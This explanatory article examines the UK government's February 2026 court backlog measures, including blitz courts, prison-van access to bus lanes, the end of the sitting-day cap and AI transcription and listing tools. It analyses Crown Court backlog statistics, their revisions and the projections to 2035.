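# Blitz courts, prison vans in bus lanes and David Lammy's other court backlog measures of February 2026

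## What was announced in February 2026 and who can carry it out

On 24 February 2026 David Lammy, then Lord Chancellor and Deputy Prime Minister, announced a package of measures to cut delay in the courts of England and Wales. The Lord Chancellor is the minister responsible for the courts, and as Secretary of State for Justice he also runs the Ministry of Justice. Several of the measures used artificial intelligence (AI). The others were "blitz" courts that take a run of similar cases together, access to bus lanes for the vans that bring prisoners to court, national rules on scheduling, an end to the cap on Crown Court days, and a new computer system for the High Court. Most of the measures responded to a queue of almost 80,000 cases in the Crown Court, roughly double the number in 2019.

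Lammy could order little of the package himself. Judges control the scheduling of cases, councils control most bus lanes, and private contractors drive the prison vans. A minister's promise in this area can therefore mean anything from funding a measure to asking someone else to carry it out.

### The courts and the road to a jury trial

Nearly every criminal case in England and Wales starts in a magistrates' court, and most finish there. Magistrates are trained volunteers who sit in panels of two or three with a legal adviser; sometimes a professional district judge sits alone instead. There is no jury. The Crown Court tries the more serious cases. If the defendant pleads not guilty, a jury of twelve decides on guilt, and the judge rules on the law and passes any sentence. In *We are calling time on the justice system of the past*, the speech that launched the package, Lammy said that 3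 per cent of criminal trial cases go before a jury.

The type of offence determines which court takes a case. Magistrates try the least serious ("summary") offences, such as common assault and most motoring offences. Murder, rape and robbery must go to the Crown Court. Either court can try the "either-way" offences in between, such as theft and actual bodily harm. In these cases, the magistrates first ask the defendant how he will plead. If he does not admit the offence, they decide whether the case is too serious for them, given that they can at present impose no more than 12 months in prison. If it is, they send it to the Crown Court. If they are willing to keep it, the defendant can still insist on a jury, which lawyers call electing.

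The Crown Court aims to hold a first hearing within about a month of receiving a case. A defendant who pleads guilty goes on to be sentenced. If the defendant pleads not guilty, the judge sets a timetable for the evidence and the court sets a trial date, which may now be years away. A judge, a courtroom, a jury, two sets of lawyers and the witnesses must all be available on that date, and a prison van must bring the defendant if they are in custody.

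Listing means deciding when, where and before which judge the court will hear a case. Court staff do the daily work under the direction of judges. They have a limited number of sitting days to allocate, each of which is one day on which one courtroom sits with a judge. The government funds the Crown Court by the sitting day and until April 2026 also capped the number, most recently at 111,250 a year, according to the Criminal Bar Association's *CBA Note on Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026).

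Court statistics class a trial that does not go ahead on the day as either cracked or ineffective. A cracked trial needs no new date, usually because the defendant has pleaded guilty at the last moment or the prosecution has dropped the case. An ineffective trial does need a new date, for example because the defendant did not arrive from prison, a witness fell ill, or the previous trial overran and no courtroom was free. Either can leave a courtroom empty and send witnesses home without testifying, but only an ineffective trial leaves the case in the queue. The blitz courts announced in February are meant to bring guilty pleas forward so that fewer trials crack on the day, while the prison-van measures are aimed at one cause of ineffective trials.

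The High Court's work is mainly civil. It hears large commercial disputes and challenges to the decisions of public bodies, while the County Court takes most ordinary claims over money, housing and injury. Better software in the High Court cannot shorten the wait for a jury trial, though it may well be worth having.

### From the Leveson review to the speech

Most of the criminal measures came from Sir Brian Leveson, a retired senior judge whom the government had asked to review the criminal courts. Part 1 of his review, published in July 2025, covered which courts should try which cases and when a jury should sit. The government replied in December 2025 with a plan to keep more cases in the magistrates' courts and to let judges try some Crown Court cases alone. Part 2, published on 4 February 2026, made 135 recommendations on efficiency, including on listing, video hearings and prisoner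 transport.

Lammy responded to Part 2 within three weeks, in a speech at the Microsoft AI Tour at the ExCeL centre in London. He began with a recent visit to the Ontario Court of Justice in Toronto, which he held up as a model. The same day, he gave the House of Commons his formal response in a written statement, *Court Modernisation* (UK Parliament, 2026). In it he called the response interim and took up only a small part of Leveson's recommendations.

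Where the speech and the written statement differ, the statement is usually more cautiously worded. Lammy said in the speech that blitz courts in London "will focus" on assaults on emergency workers from April 2026, but according to the statement "there are plans to use them" in this way, at the discretion of judges. He also said in the speech that he had agreed a pilot with Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, which would include equipment to turn traffic lights green for prison vans. In the statement he told MPs only that the government was "working closely" with TfL to reduce delays, and the ministry's press release, *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*, is no more specific. These differences don't prove that the pilot was in doubt, but they suggest that the speech is a less reliable guide to what the government had committed to.

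### The package, and who has to act

The table lists the main measures that do not rely on AI. "No number" means Lammy attributed the idea to Leveson without citing a numbered recommendation.

| Measure | Leveson recommendation | Who has the power to act | Date or sum promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| More blitz courts | Endorsed, no number | Judges decide; the ministry funds the days | London from April 2026 |
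| National Listing Framework | 92 | The Lady Chief Justice | None given |
| Case co-ordinators in every Crown Court centre | 109 | The ministry pays for staff; they use powers delegated from judges | None given |
| No cap on Crown Court sitting days | None cited | The Lord Chancellor, by agreement with senior judges | 2026–27 "and beyond"; part of £2.78 billion for courts and tribunals in the first year |
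| More magistrates | None cited | The ministry funds recruitment and training | 21,000 magistrates by 2029 |
| Prison vans in bus lanes | Yes, no number | Councils; ministers can issue guidance | None given |
| London pilot for prison vans | None cited | TfL, with the ministry and its contractors | None given |
| Oversight body for prisoner transport | Answers several on late arrivals, no number | The ministers for courts and for prisons, as chairs | None given |
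| More video hearings | Yes, no number | Judges decide; the ministry buys the equipment | None given |
| Digital system for the High Court | None cited | The ministry | More than £20 million |
| Further digital work in the County Court | None cited | The ministry | More than £50 million |

Statute divides responsibility for the courts between ministers and judges. Under the Constitutional Reform Act 2005, the head of the judiciary, at present the Lady Chief Justice, Baroness Carr, is responsible for deploying judges and allocating work within the courts. Under the Courts Act 2003, the Lord Chancellor must provide an efficient and effective system to support that work. Roughly, ministers supply the money, buildings, staff and equipment, and judges decide what happens to cases. There is a good reason for judges to keep control of listing. The state prosecutes almost every case in the Crown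 Court and is often the defendant in the High Court, so a minister who could choose the judge or delay the hearing could influence the result.

Lammy acknowledged the division of powers between ministers and judges whenever it came up. He announced the National Listing Framework, for example, but the Lady Chief Justice would publish it because he had no power to write such rules himself. He wanted it to end what he called a postcode lottery, in which the handling of a rape case depends on the court that receives it. Judges also choose whether to hold blitz courts and which offences to include. The ministry can fund enough sitting days for judges to run them without taking time from other cases.

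Lammy had more control over sitting days than over his other promises, but even here the ministry described an agreement with the senior judiciary, which guaranteed that sitting days would not be capped in the coming year. Funding allows courts to sit, but a hearing also needs a judge, advocates and a defendant present.

The ministry can pay for case co-ordinators, but they need delegated judicial powers to do their work. They are court officers who prepare cases for hearing, and Lammy compared them to nurse practitioners who free doctors for the harder decisions. His examples of their work were granting extensions of time, approving live video links and appointing advocates to cross-examine, which a judge would otherwise do. Responsibility for video hearings is also divided between the ministry and the judiciary. The ministry pays for screens and connections, the senior judiciary was preparing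 guidance on a "remote first" principle, and the court decides whether to use video in each hearing. Leveson wanted trials to remain in person by default, and Lammy accepted that.

Lammy had the least control over the roads. Councils already have the power to admit prison vans to their bus lanes, and vans were using them in Manchester, Bristol, Salford and Nottingham. Elsewhere, the ministry promised to work with the Department for Transport on guidance to local authorities, but councils can still choose not to use the power. The ministry has more leverage over the Prisoner Escort and Custody Services (PECS), the contracted service that moves prisoners to court and guards them there, because it is the customer. Yet a van can also be late because the prison was slow to hand the prisoner over, and a prisoner who arrives on time can still wait in the court's cells. The written statement mentions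 delays at all these points, and Lammy's response was a body, chaired by the courts and prisons ministers, to review the whole transfer process.

Much of the speech was about AI. Probation officers already used a tool called Justice Transcribe to record their meetings with offenders, and Lammy said it had transcribed more than 150,000 meetings and saved 25,000 hours. The ministry was testing similar transcription in courts and tribunals, where some immigration judges used it to help with notes and written remarks. A pilot in the magistrates' courts covered transcribing material and summarising judgments, and the press release also listed using AI to anonymise court material. Lammy promised over £12 million extra in 2026–27 to expand AI work, with more investment in the Justice AI Unit, his department's in-house team. He also announced an academy and fellowship scheme to recruit engineers,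 and the trial of an AI listing assistant for judges, which had already begun at Preston and Isleworth Crown Courts.

### The separate plan for trials without juries

In the same speech, Lammy argued for a much more contested change, which needed an Act of Parliament. The Ministry of Justice's *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), introduced the next day, would have created a Bench Division of the Crown Court in which a judge alone tried either-way cases likely to end in a prison sentence of three years or less. JUSTICE, a law reform charity that opposes limits on jury trial, points out that Leveson had proposed a milder change for those cases, a judge sitting with two magistrates. Lammy cited the Leveson review's prediction that trials without a jury would take at least 20 per cent less time, and said that about three-quarters of Crown Court trials would still have a jury. Critics answered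 that juries had not caused the backlog. The Criminal Bar Association, which represents criminal barristers, blamed years of limits on sitting days, and noted that both Leveson and the courts minister, Sarah Sackman, had accepted that juries were not the cause.

The legal journalist Joshua Rozenberg wrote in *Trials without juries* (2026) that the Bill had received relatively little attention, and that "only a cynic" would suspect Lammy of using a big speech the day before to distract from it. Baroness Carr did not take a side and said that policy decisions were now for Parliament.

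By the start of September the United Kingdom had a new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham (Hansard Society, *Parliament Matters Bulletin*, 2026). On 4 October Alex Norris, who by then held Lammy's former office of Lord Chancellor and Justice Secretary, dropped the three-year scheme (Ministry of Justice, *Justice reforms to be rolled out faster*, 2026). He gave two reasons that are somewhat at odds. In the ministry's announcement he said he had "heard the strength of feeling" against the proposal. He also argued that judge-only trials would have been "complicated to implement" and would have slowed the whole package of reforms (Lithgow, *Court backlogs will still fall despite jury trials U-turn, Alex Norris says*, 2026). The Irish Times' *Britain scraps heavily criticised plans to curb jury trials after backlash* (2026) emphasised the first reason.

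The Bill would still end the defendant's right to elect a jury in either-way cases, so that the court alone decides where to try them. It would also allow ministers to raise the magistrates' sentencing limit from 12 months to 18 or 24, and replace the automatic right of appeal from the magistrates' court to the Crown Court with a right to ask for permission to appeal. Judges would try technical and lengthy fraud and financial cases without a jury. According to UK Parliament's page on the *Courts and Tribunals Bill* (2026), the Bill had its last stages in the Commons on 13 October and its report stage in the House of Lords on 1 December. On 2 December the page listed no third reading in the Lords, so the Bill was not yet law.

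None of the measures in the table is in the Bill, and the October retreat did not change their legal position. The retreat may have strengthened them politically, because a government that has given up its boldest structural change has more need for the efficiency measures to work. On 4 October the Ministry of Justice promised to publish its full response to both parts of Leveson's review "in the coming weeks". Sackman said the response would include steps to make the courts more efficient, such as AI support for listing, more virtual hearings and getting defendants to court on time.

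## How large the Crown Court backlog is and how to read the figures

The Crown Court had a record 80,829 open cases on 30 June 2026, up from about 38,000 at the end of 2019. The number rose by about 6,000 during 2025 and has hardly risen since. Barristers and ministers draw opposite conclusions from that pause, and part of their argument depends on changes smaller than the errors in the data.

### What the ministry counts

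The Ministry of Justice's *Courts data* (2026) defines the open caseload, usually called the backlog, as the number of cases with at least one offence still incomplete on the last day of the period. The ministry counts live cases on the courts' computer system rather than calculating the figure from receipts (cases arriving) and disposals (cases completed), and the two methods rarely agree exactly. The Crown Court began 2025 with 74,472 open cases, received 120,693 and completed 114,490, which should have left 80,675, but the count was 80,462. For 2023, the difference was 811 cases. Some of the mismatch probably arises because courts enter results after the ministry has first collected the data, which can change the disposals figures.

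| Year | Cases received | Cases completed | Open on 31 December |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 112,020 | 120,135 | 43,170 |
| 2017 | 109,397 | 113,039 | 39,082 |
| 2018 | 98,130 | 103,618 | 33,188 |
| 2019 | 102,487 | 97,373 | 38,341 |
| 2020 | 95,549 | 76,572 | 57,378 |
| 2021 | 95,594 | 93,399 | 59,008 |
| 2022 | 94,798 | 90,124 | 63,142 |
| 2023 | 107,417 | 102,149 | 67,599 |
| 2024 | 121,659 | 114,237 | 74,472 |
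| 2025 | 120,693 | 114,490 | 80,462 |

The backlog started to grow in 2019, before the pandemic, when the Crown Court completed fewer cases than it received. The first year of the pandemic added 19,000 cases, or 45 per cent of the rise between 2019 and 2025. Since 2023 the court has completed many more cases than it did in 2019, but the number it receives has grown faster.

Some cases in the backlog are not late. The Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2026) points out that the figure can never be zero, because it includes cases that have only just arrived and cases about to finish. At each year's rate of completion, the 38,341 cases open at the end of 2019 amounted to just under five months of work, and the 80,462 open at the end of 2025 to more than eight.

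Each case also counts as one in the backlog, whether it is an appeal from the magistrates' court, a sentencing or a long jury trial. According to the Ministry of Justice factsheet *Criminal Court Reform*, jury trials make up 12 per cent of completed cases and take 64 per cent of hearing time. Violent and sexual offences grew from 33 per cent of open cases in September 2019 to 49 per cent in September 2025, so the amount of work waiting has probably more than doubled.

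### Revisions, and the fall of early 2026

When Lammy spoke of almost 80,000 cases in February 2026, the latest official figure was 79,619, for the end of September 2025, from the Ministry of Justice's *Criminal court statistics quarterly* (2025). The ministry has since changed that figure. It takes the numbers from live databases and revises earlier quarters whenever it publishes a new one.

| Date of count | First published | Later figures |
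|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 76,957 | 76,357 |
| 30 June 2025 | 78,329 | 78,096 |
| 30 September 2025 | 79,619 | 79,446 |
| 31 December 2025 | 80,203 | 80,098, then 80,462 |

Most of the revisions were downward. The Ministry of Justice cut its first figure for March 2025 by 600 cases, for example, and the one for June by 233. But in September 2026 it raised the whole series, including the count for December 2019, which rose from 38,108 to 38,341. Late results from a few courts would hardly change a figure nearly seven years old, so the ministry had probably changed how it extracts or cleans the data.

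It is therefore safer to compare quarters within a single release. For example, the magistrates' courts' open caseload rose by 2 per cent between December 2025 and March 2026 on the revised figures. The figures first published for each quarter, 379,437 and 370,222, suggest a drop of about 9,000 cases because the ministry later revised the December figure down.

The Crown Court had 80,061 open cases in March 2026, according to figures published in June, 37 fewer than the 80,098 the same release gives for December. In *Crown Court Backlogs Stabilise* (2026), the Criminal Bar Association welcomed the first quarterly fall in three years and argued that it cast doubt on the case for limiting jury trials. Sackman, the courts minister, replied that "at this pace, it could take nearly 300 years to clear the backlog", the Law Gazette reported. Her figure is right only if clearing the backlog means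 returning to the 2019 level, because reducing open cases to zero at 37 a quarter would take about 540 years.

The comparison was fair because both figures came from the same release, but a change of 37 cases is too small to rely on. *Courts data*, which includes the September revisions, gives no new figure for March. If the ministry raised the March figure by as much as December's, it would be 80,425. Receipts exceeded disposals by 397 between April and June, and subtracting that from the June count gives 80,432. Both estimates imply a fall of 30 to 40 cases. But calculations from receipts and disposals missed the actual count by 213 cases in 2025 and by more than 500 in each of the four years before, so they are too imprecise to show whether the backlog fell or rose slightly. The backlog was flat in the first quarter of 2026 and then rose by roughly 400 in the second.

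The change in the backlog also varied widely between regions. The Criminal Bar Association pointed to falls of 2.3 to 3.1 per cent over the quarter in the South East, North West, North East and Wales. Together, those four areas had 1,126 fewer open cases. As the national total fell by only 37, the rest of the country must have gained almost 1,100. London already had the largest backlog, with 19,339 cases at the end of 2025, up 21 per cent on a year earlier.

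The barristers' claim that the backlog had stabilised is better supported. It grew by about 500 cases a month in 2025 and by about 60 a month in the first half of 2026. It is less clear that the courts caused the slowdown. Between April and June 2026 the Crown Court received 28,234 cases, 6 per cent below its quarterly average for 2025, and completed 27,837, 3 per cent below. At least in that quarter, growth slowed because fewer cases arrived. These were also the first three months without a cap on sitting days. The court did list slightly more trials than its 2025 average, and trials take up most of its time, so completions may understate the work done, and one quarter is limited evidence in any case.

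### The age of cases and the length of waits

The total levelled off, but the cases in it kept getting older. The number open for a year or more passed 20,000 for the first time in September 2025, then reached 21,002 in December and 22,124 in March 2026. The median age of an open case was about 90 days in 2019, 188 days in December 2025 and 196 days in March 2026, above the previous peak of 190 during the pandemic.

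The proportion of old cases is less clear. The Ministry of Justice gave it as 28 per cent for December 2025, but the 21,002 old cases were 26 per cent of the 80,203 cases it then reported, so the ministry either left some cases out of the total or made a mistake. The "almost a third" in its October 2026 announcement may have the same problem.

To argue for reform, the Ministry of Justice under Lammy publicised an average Crown Court wait of more than 255 days, and 423 days for rape victims. It also said that 6,000 cases had been waiting over two years and that 2,000 rape cases had been waiting a year or more. The 255-day figure is probably a mean, so a minority of very long cases would raise it. The median time from a case's arrival at the Crown Court to its completion was 164 days in the last quarter of 2025.

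Neither average is a good guide to the wait for a contested trial, because most defendants plead guilty and their cases finish sooner. For defendants who pleaded not guilty and went before a jury, the median was 410 days. Their median wait for the main hearing to begin was 48.9 weeks, up from 27.1 weeks at the end of 2019. Victims wait longer than this, because the figures leave out the police investigation and the time before the case reached the Crown Court.

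All these waiting times come from completed cases, so a case that has been open for three years does not affect them until it ends. If judges work through the oldest cases first, the published waits will get longer before they get shorter, even though the courts are doing what victims want.

### Trials that do not go ahead

In 2025 the courts listed 30,101 Crown Court trials, and only 44 per cent went ahead as planned. Another 31 per cent (about 9,300) cracked, and 25 per cent (about 7,500) were ineffective and needed a new date. The rates were the same in April to June 2026.

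The ineffective rate has risen since 2019, when it was 16 per cent, while the cracked rate has fallen slightly from 34 per cent. By bringing guilty pleas forward, blitz courts would therefore address cracked trials, a long-standing source of waste, rather than the newer problem of a higher ineffective rate. Overlisting, where a court books more trials than it can hear, was the largest cause of ineffective trials at the end of 2025, accounting for 26 per cent. A defendant's absence accounted for 11 per cent, and an unprepared prosecution for 10 per cent. In 2024, the lack of an available advocate caused 15 per cent.

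The two kinds of failure are connected. Courts overlist partly because they expect some trials to crack. When fewer crack than expected, some witnesses and lawyers turn up for trials that have no courtroom. Earlier guilty pleas would make the lists more predictable and could reduce both kinds of failure.

Neither rate includes vacated trials, which the court removes from the list before the day. There were 5,788 in the last quarter of 2025, a record and 19 per cent more than a year earlier. A third were vacated after the defendant changed their plea to guilty, and another 14 per cent because the court expected to run short of time. A court that postpones trials early will have a lower ineffective rate than one that postpones them on the day, even though the victim gets a new date in both cases.

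### The projections to 2035

The ministry published its modelling with the Courts and Tribunals Bill and said the modelling had been independently audited, according to the Law Gazette. The factsheet sets out five paths. In the table, "investment" means more sitting days, and "reform" means the Bill's changes to which cases need a Crown Court jury.

| Open cases in March | No extra investment | Investment | Investment and efficiency | Investment and reform | All three |
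|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 | 84,000 |
| 2029 | 119,000 | 113,000 | 106,000 | 89,000 | 83,000 |
| 2030 | 134,000 | 123,000 | 111,000 | 92,000 | 82,000 |
| 2035 | 205,000 | 174,000 | 133,000 | 87,000 | 49,000 |

The first path keeps the Crown Court at 111,250 sitting days a year. The others raise that to 117,000 by 2028–29. A separate forecast puts demand 7 per cent higher by March 2030 than in the year to June 2025, measured in cases, which the Ministry of Justice attributes to extra charges following police recruitment. The ministry's formal impact assessment, *Courts and Tribunals Bill (Structural Criminal Court Reform)* (2026), estimates that this workload will need 139,000 sitting days a year by the end of the decade. With 117,000 available, the court would be 22,000 days short each year, and the model shows the backlog then growing by roughly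 10,000 cases a year.

In the model, reform starts in March 2028 and removes 27,000 days of demand. Efficiency gains reach about 5 per cent in 2028–29 and 10 per cent two years later. These gains cut the projected 2035 backlog by about 40,000 cases, with or without reform. But the 10 per cent is an assumption, and the factsheet does not break it down by measure, so it is unclear how much blitz courts or faster prison vans would contribute.

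The ministry calls the figures beyond five years "illustrative and experimental" because they just extend the earlier assumptions. With investment but no reform, the projected backlog in 2035 ranges from 138,000 if demand stays at its recent level to 204,000 if it grows quickly. The widely quoted figure of 200,000 assumes no extra sitting days, which stopped being government policy when the cap on sitting days ended in April 2026.

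So far the backlog has run well below the forecast. All five paths start from 84,000 in March 2026, and the count was 80,061, or perhaps 400 more after the September revision. To rejoin the central path by March 2027, the backlog would have to grow by about 12,000 in nine months. Even to reach the low-demand path's 107,000 in March 2030, it would have to grow by nearly 7,000 a year. An earlier forecast was too low. In *Crown Court open caseload projections 2025 to 2029*, the Ministry of Justice acknowledged that the backlog in March 2025 was already about 1,500 above projection, because courts had sat fewer days than planned and more cases had arrived. The current gap of 4,000 is a good reason to treat the central path as too high for now, though it does not refute a ten-year model.

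The Criminal Bar Association went further and called the prediction "an exercise in fearmongering". Some of its criticism is mistaken. It presented 200,000 by 2035 and 123,000 by 2030 as different predictions, when the first is a projection without investment and the second a projection with it. It also described the first as growth of 16.5 per cent a year, but the compound rate is nearer 11 per cent. Its complaint that the government had not disclosed the underlying calculations is more serious. The Institute for Government, a think tank, judged the ministry's approach to modelling the reforms sound but some of the assumptions highly uncertain, above all those about how many cases would stay in the magistrates' courts.

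The reform paths are also out of date, because in October the government dropped most of the judge-only trials. These accounted for about 5,000 of the 27,000 days saved. Losing those savings would put demand at around 117,000 days, almost exactly the planned capacity, so without efficiency gains the backlog would level off but not shrink much. This estimate is rough because the measures overlap and the government now intends to start some of them sooner. Lithgow reported that Norris, the Justice Secretary, still said backlogs would start to fall in this Parliament.

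### Whether money is enough

The government first points to rising demand. Between 2019 and 2025 arrests rose by 10 per cent and cases arriving at the Crown Court by 18 per cent, and evidence from phones and computers made trials longer. Defendants also plead guilty later. Of those who pleaded guilty before trial, 58 per cent needed more than one hearing in the third quarter of 2025, up from 44 per cent six years earlier. Leveson's Independent Review of the Criminal Courts describes a self-reinforcing cycle in which shortages of staff and advocates delay trials further, and distant trial dates give guilty defendants less reason to plead guilty early.

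On the ministry's figures, money cannot close the gap quickly. Even with no financial limit, the courts could manage at most 113,000 sitting days in 2026–27, because there are too few judges and lawyers for more. Leveson concluded that neither more funding nor greater efficiency would be enough without structural reform.

The barristers' organisations blame the state for creating the shortage. The Criminal Bar Association complains about limits on sitting days. The Bar Council (2026), which represents all barristers in England and Wales, adds crumbling buildings and prisoners who arrive late or at the wrong court. It says that extra sitting days and courtrooms cut the backlog at Maidstone and Canterbury, and that giving priority to domestic abuse cases at Preston cut the wait for a listing by 16 per cent. These examples are encouraging, but the Bar Council chose them to make a case and did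 not compare them with similar courts elsewhere.

The long series gives the barristers some support. In 2016 the Crown Court completed 120,135 cases, almost as many as arrived in 2025, so the same output would have roughly kept pace with new cases that year. But cases have become more complex since 2016. The Institute for Fiscal Studies, an economic research institute, found that a slump in productivity after the pandemic was a major reason for the growing backlog, and that greater complexity explained only part of it. By the end of 2024 productivity, adjusted for complexity, had recovered to its earlier level, but that was not enough to reduce the backlog.

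The Criminal Bar Association and the ministry agree on more of the facts than their language suggests. The association accepts that there are too few judges, barristers and staff for courts to use all the extra sitting days. Its members think better funding would bring those people back, while the ministry doubts that it can recruit and train enough of them within a few years. The figures due on 10 December 2026 will cover July to September, the second quarter without a cap.

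## How a blitz court is run, and the first London one

A blitz court takes a group of similar cases out of the ordinary queue and hears them close together. Judges had used the method for years before Lammy made it government policy. The first London scheme was due to start in April 2026 at the Central Criminal Court (the Old Bailey), where two courtrooms would hear more than 600 cases of assault on emergency workers. These cases are less than 1 per cent of the national backlog, so clearing all of them would hardly reduce it. The scheme is more interesting as a test of whether defendants plead guilty sooner when their trial is weeks away instead of years. By early December the ministry had apparently not published any results.

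### From the case list to the courtroom

Lammy's written statement to the UK Parliament gave no step-by-step procedure, and practice varies from court to court. Accounts of the London and Nottingham schemes suggest roughly this sequence:

1. Judges choose a type of case. There must be enough cases to fill a courtroom, and they should be simple enough for staff to predict how long each will take.
2. Court staff search the lists for cases of that type, at several courts if necessary, and move them to one place.
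3. Staff bring the hearing dates forward and tell the lawyers.
4. Prosecutors review each case before the new date. They check that they still have a realistic prospect of conviction and that the charge is the right one. They may drop the case or offer a lesser charge.
5. One judge hears the cases back to back, dealing with the same law and the same kind of evidence all day.
6. When a defendant pleads guilty or the prosecution drops a case, the court goes straight on to the next one in the group.

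Much of the time saved should come from the last step. If an ordinary court sets aside two days for a trial and the defendant pleads guilty on the first morning, the courtroom is empty for most of those two days unless another trial is ready. Overlisting reduces that risk but causes ineffective trials.

A blitz court has the same uncertainty but spreads it over more cases. If each of ten trials has a 40 per cent chance of collapsing, independently of the others, between two and six will collapse about nine times in ten. Staff can plan for that range more easily than for a single trial that either fills the courtroom or leaves it empty. But the next defendant, barristers and witnesses must be nearby, so some people still have to wait.

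### Why defendants might plead guilty sooner

A defendant on bail with a trial date in 2029 loses little for now by pleading not guilty. Leveson argued in the overview of the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts that some defendants also hope delay will cause victims and witnesses to withdraw. If the court moves the trial to next month, the defendant gains much less by holding out. The ministry used the same reasoning in *Deputy Prime Minister sets out vision for the justice system*.

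The argument is weaker for the offence London chose. Police officers and paramedics are probably less likely than other victims to give up on a case, so a defendant accused of assaulting one had less to gain from delay.

The sentencing discount may not help much either. It is largest for defendants who plead guilty at the first opportunity and shrinks as the trial approaches. Most defendants in a trial blitz have already pleaded not guilty, so they have missed the largest discount, and a new trial date does not restore it. In its evidence to Leveson, the Bar Council proposed a short-term discount of up to a third for anyone who pleads guilty before their case reaches trial. The London scheme does not seem to include this.

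The prosecutors' review may matter as much as the new date. *Ten cases a day* (BBC News, 2026) reported that early review leads prosecutors to discontinue some cases and offer lesser charges in others. Ending a weak case early spares everyone a trial, but a victim who has waited two years may not see that as faster justice.

Courts could get this benefit without a blitz. In November 2021, officials in Greater Manchester were still deciding whether to hold one. In the meantime they introduced "enhanced engagement", in which the two sides and the court reviewed each case between the first hearing and the trial date, according to the Manchester Law Society's *Letter to all contracted Defence Practitioners Circulated by the Legal Aid Agency* (2021). If cases settle mainly because lawyers have to read the papers earlier, a deadline for this review might achieve much of what a blitz does.

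Leveson's wider argument supports the method, beyond the endorsement that Lammy cited. He criticised the court time lost to overlisting and late pleas, and recommended routinely moving cases between Crown Courts to use spare capacity, as the London scheme does.

There is little evidence that blitz courts produce earlier pleas. Leveson also wanted to pilot a later first hearing in the Crown Court, to give the two sides more time to talk. The Judiciary of England and Wales replied in its *Judicial Response to the Independent Review of the Criminal Courts* (2026) that it had seen no reliable evidence that this would lead to more guilty pleas. The claim for blitz courts also depends on a theory about what makes defendants plead guilty. A fair test would compare similar defendants in blitz and ordinary lists, but nobody seems to have published one.

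### Earlier blitzes of trials and of sentencing hearings

After the riots of summer 2011, courts used blitz hearings to deal with large numbers of public disorder cases. Magistrates' courts returned to the idea as they recovered from the pandemic. HMCTS, the agency that runs the courts, described their "trial blitzes" in *Local court initiatives making a difference to our recovery* (2021). These courts opened extra rooms or took over underused ones, then listed four or five short, routine trials a day for a week or two.

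In one example, staff moved traffic trials from Lincolnshire and Northamptonshire to dedicated courts in Leicestershire, which cleared 24 trials each. This freed about 200 hours in the two counties for more important trials. These figures are unusually precise for a blitz, but the 200 hours are not a net saving because the Leicestershire courts spent time on the traffic cases. Magistrates sit without a jury, so their trials are quicker to start and easier to swap than Crown Court trials.

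Greater Manchester's Crown Courts tried a related approach in 2021, separating old cases from new ones by date instead of by offence. The recovery plan of the Greater Manchester Crown Courts (2021) gave every case sent for trial from 1 June a first hearing 35 days later. Cases in which the defendant had pleaded not guilty at a hearing on or before 2 July became a fixed, "ringfenced" backlog. The courts planned to keep up with new cases while clearing this backlog. No new cases can join it, so anyone can tell when the approach has succeeded.

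The Bar Council later recommended that the government explore using schemes like Greater Manchester's "Trial Blitz" elsewhere. Its support is some evidence in their favour, since barristers bear much of the inconvenience when courts move trial dates. But it is unclear how many cases the Manchester blitz cleared or how many defendants changed their pleas.

Nottingham Crown Court uses the method to sentence defendants whose guilt is already settled. A BBC reporter watched Judge Michael Auty pass ten sentences there in about five hours one day in April 2026. The first took 45 minutes. Four of the ten were for sexual offences, and the others included drug offences, public disorder and theft, so the court had grouped the cases only loosely. Nottingham holds these sessions twice a month, which at ten sentences a session would be about 240 a year.

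A sentencing blitz can cover ten cases a day, while the Crown Court as a whole completes about one per sitting day, because a sentencing hearing is only the last stage of a case. It needs no jury and usually no witnesses, and its length is fairly predictable. The defendant has already pleaded guilty or been convicted, so a sentencing blitz cannot bring pleas forward or prevent a wasted trial.

Its main benefit is probably that it keeps short hearings out of the courtrooms where juries are sitting. Judges often fit sentencing hearings in before the day's trial, and if these overrun, the jury has to wait. The Bar Council suggested something similar for small courts, which could hold trials from Monday to Thursday and leave Friday for short matters.

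Both the possible gain and the risk are larger in a trial blitz. A guilty plea can save days of court time, but a defendant who insists on a trial will use all the time the court has set aside and perhaps more. Nottingham's results are therefore a poor guide to what would happen at the Old Bailey.

### Two courtrooms at the Old Bailey

Sackman (2026) said in *Courts*, her written parliamentary answer of 9 March, that the first London blitz would have 500 sitting days. The London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association (LCCSA) gave its members the practical details in *Assault emergency worker Pilot Scheme* (2026), a notice of 3 April. One courtroom would take cases from north London and the other from south London. Some cases had trial dates as late as 2030. The scheme also covered more serious charges arising from an attack on an emergency worker, such as wounding with intent.

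The association told solicitors to watch for new dates and to warn clients that their trials might be moved earlier. It expected firms with cases in April to hear by early the following week, so some lawyers may have had only days to prepare, and none can have had much more than three weeks. It asked members to raise problems with their cases as early as possible. Its president joined a regular Friday meeting about the scheme.

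The scheme's 500 days come to 250 for each of its two courtrooms, or about a year of working days, which is longer than the word "blitz" suggests. If both courtrooms sat every working day from mid-April, they had used about two-thirds of their days by early December. That should be enough for a useful interim count of pleas, trials and dropped cases.

Official documents since the spring contain little about blitz courts. In their July response to Leveson, the judges described their other work on listing in detail but left out blitz courts. The government replied to all 180 of Leveson's recommendations on 12 October. In the press release for that reply, *Technology to bolster justice for victims as government responds to Leveson* (2026), the Ministry of Justice promoted video hearings and case co-ordinators but not blitz courts. This may be only because the scheme is small and unfinished,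 but it makes it hard to judge whether ministers still see blitz courts as an important part of the plan.

Ministers also gave different accounts of which cases would come next. In February Lammy named drug possession and commercial burglary. In March Sackman said the government would consider breaches (when an offender breaks the terms of a court order), sentencing cases and trials with no civilian witnesses. In April a ministry spokesperson told the BBC that judges would consider the two offences Lammy had named.

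Lammy chose cases by offence, while Sackman chose them mostly by how easy the hearing is to arrange. Drug possession cases often fit both lists because all the witnesses are police officers, but a burglary trial usually needs a shopkeeper or an employee to give evidence.

Sentencing hearings and breaches would produce the most completed cases per day, because neither needs a jury, but they would do little for victims waiting for a trial. Trials without civilian witnesses look like a better use of a blitz, since a court can more easily bring in police officers at short notice and the defendants can still change their plea. Judges decide which cases to include, which may explain why ministers did not settle on one list.

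### How far 500 days will go

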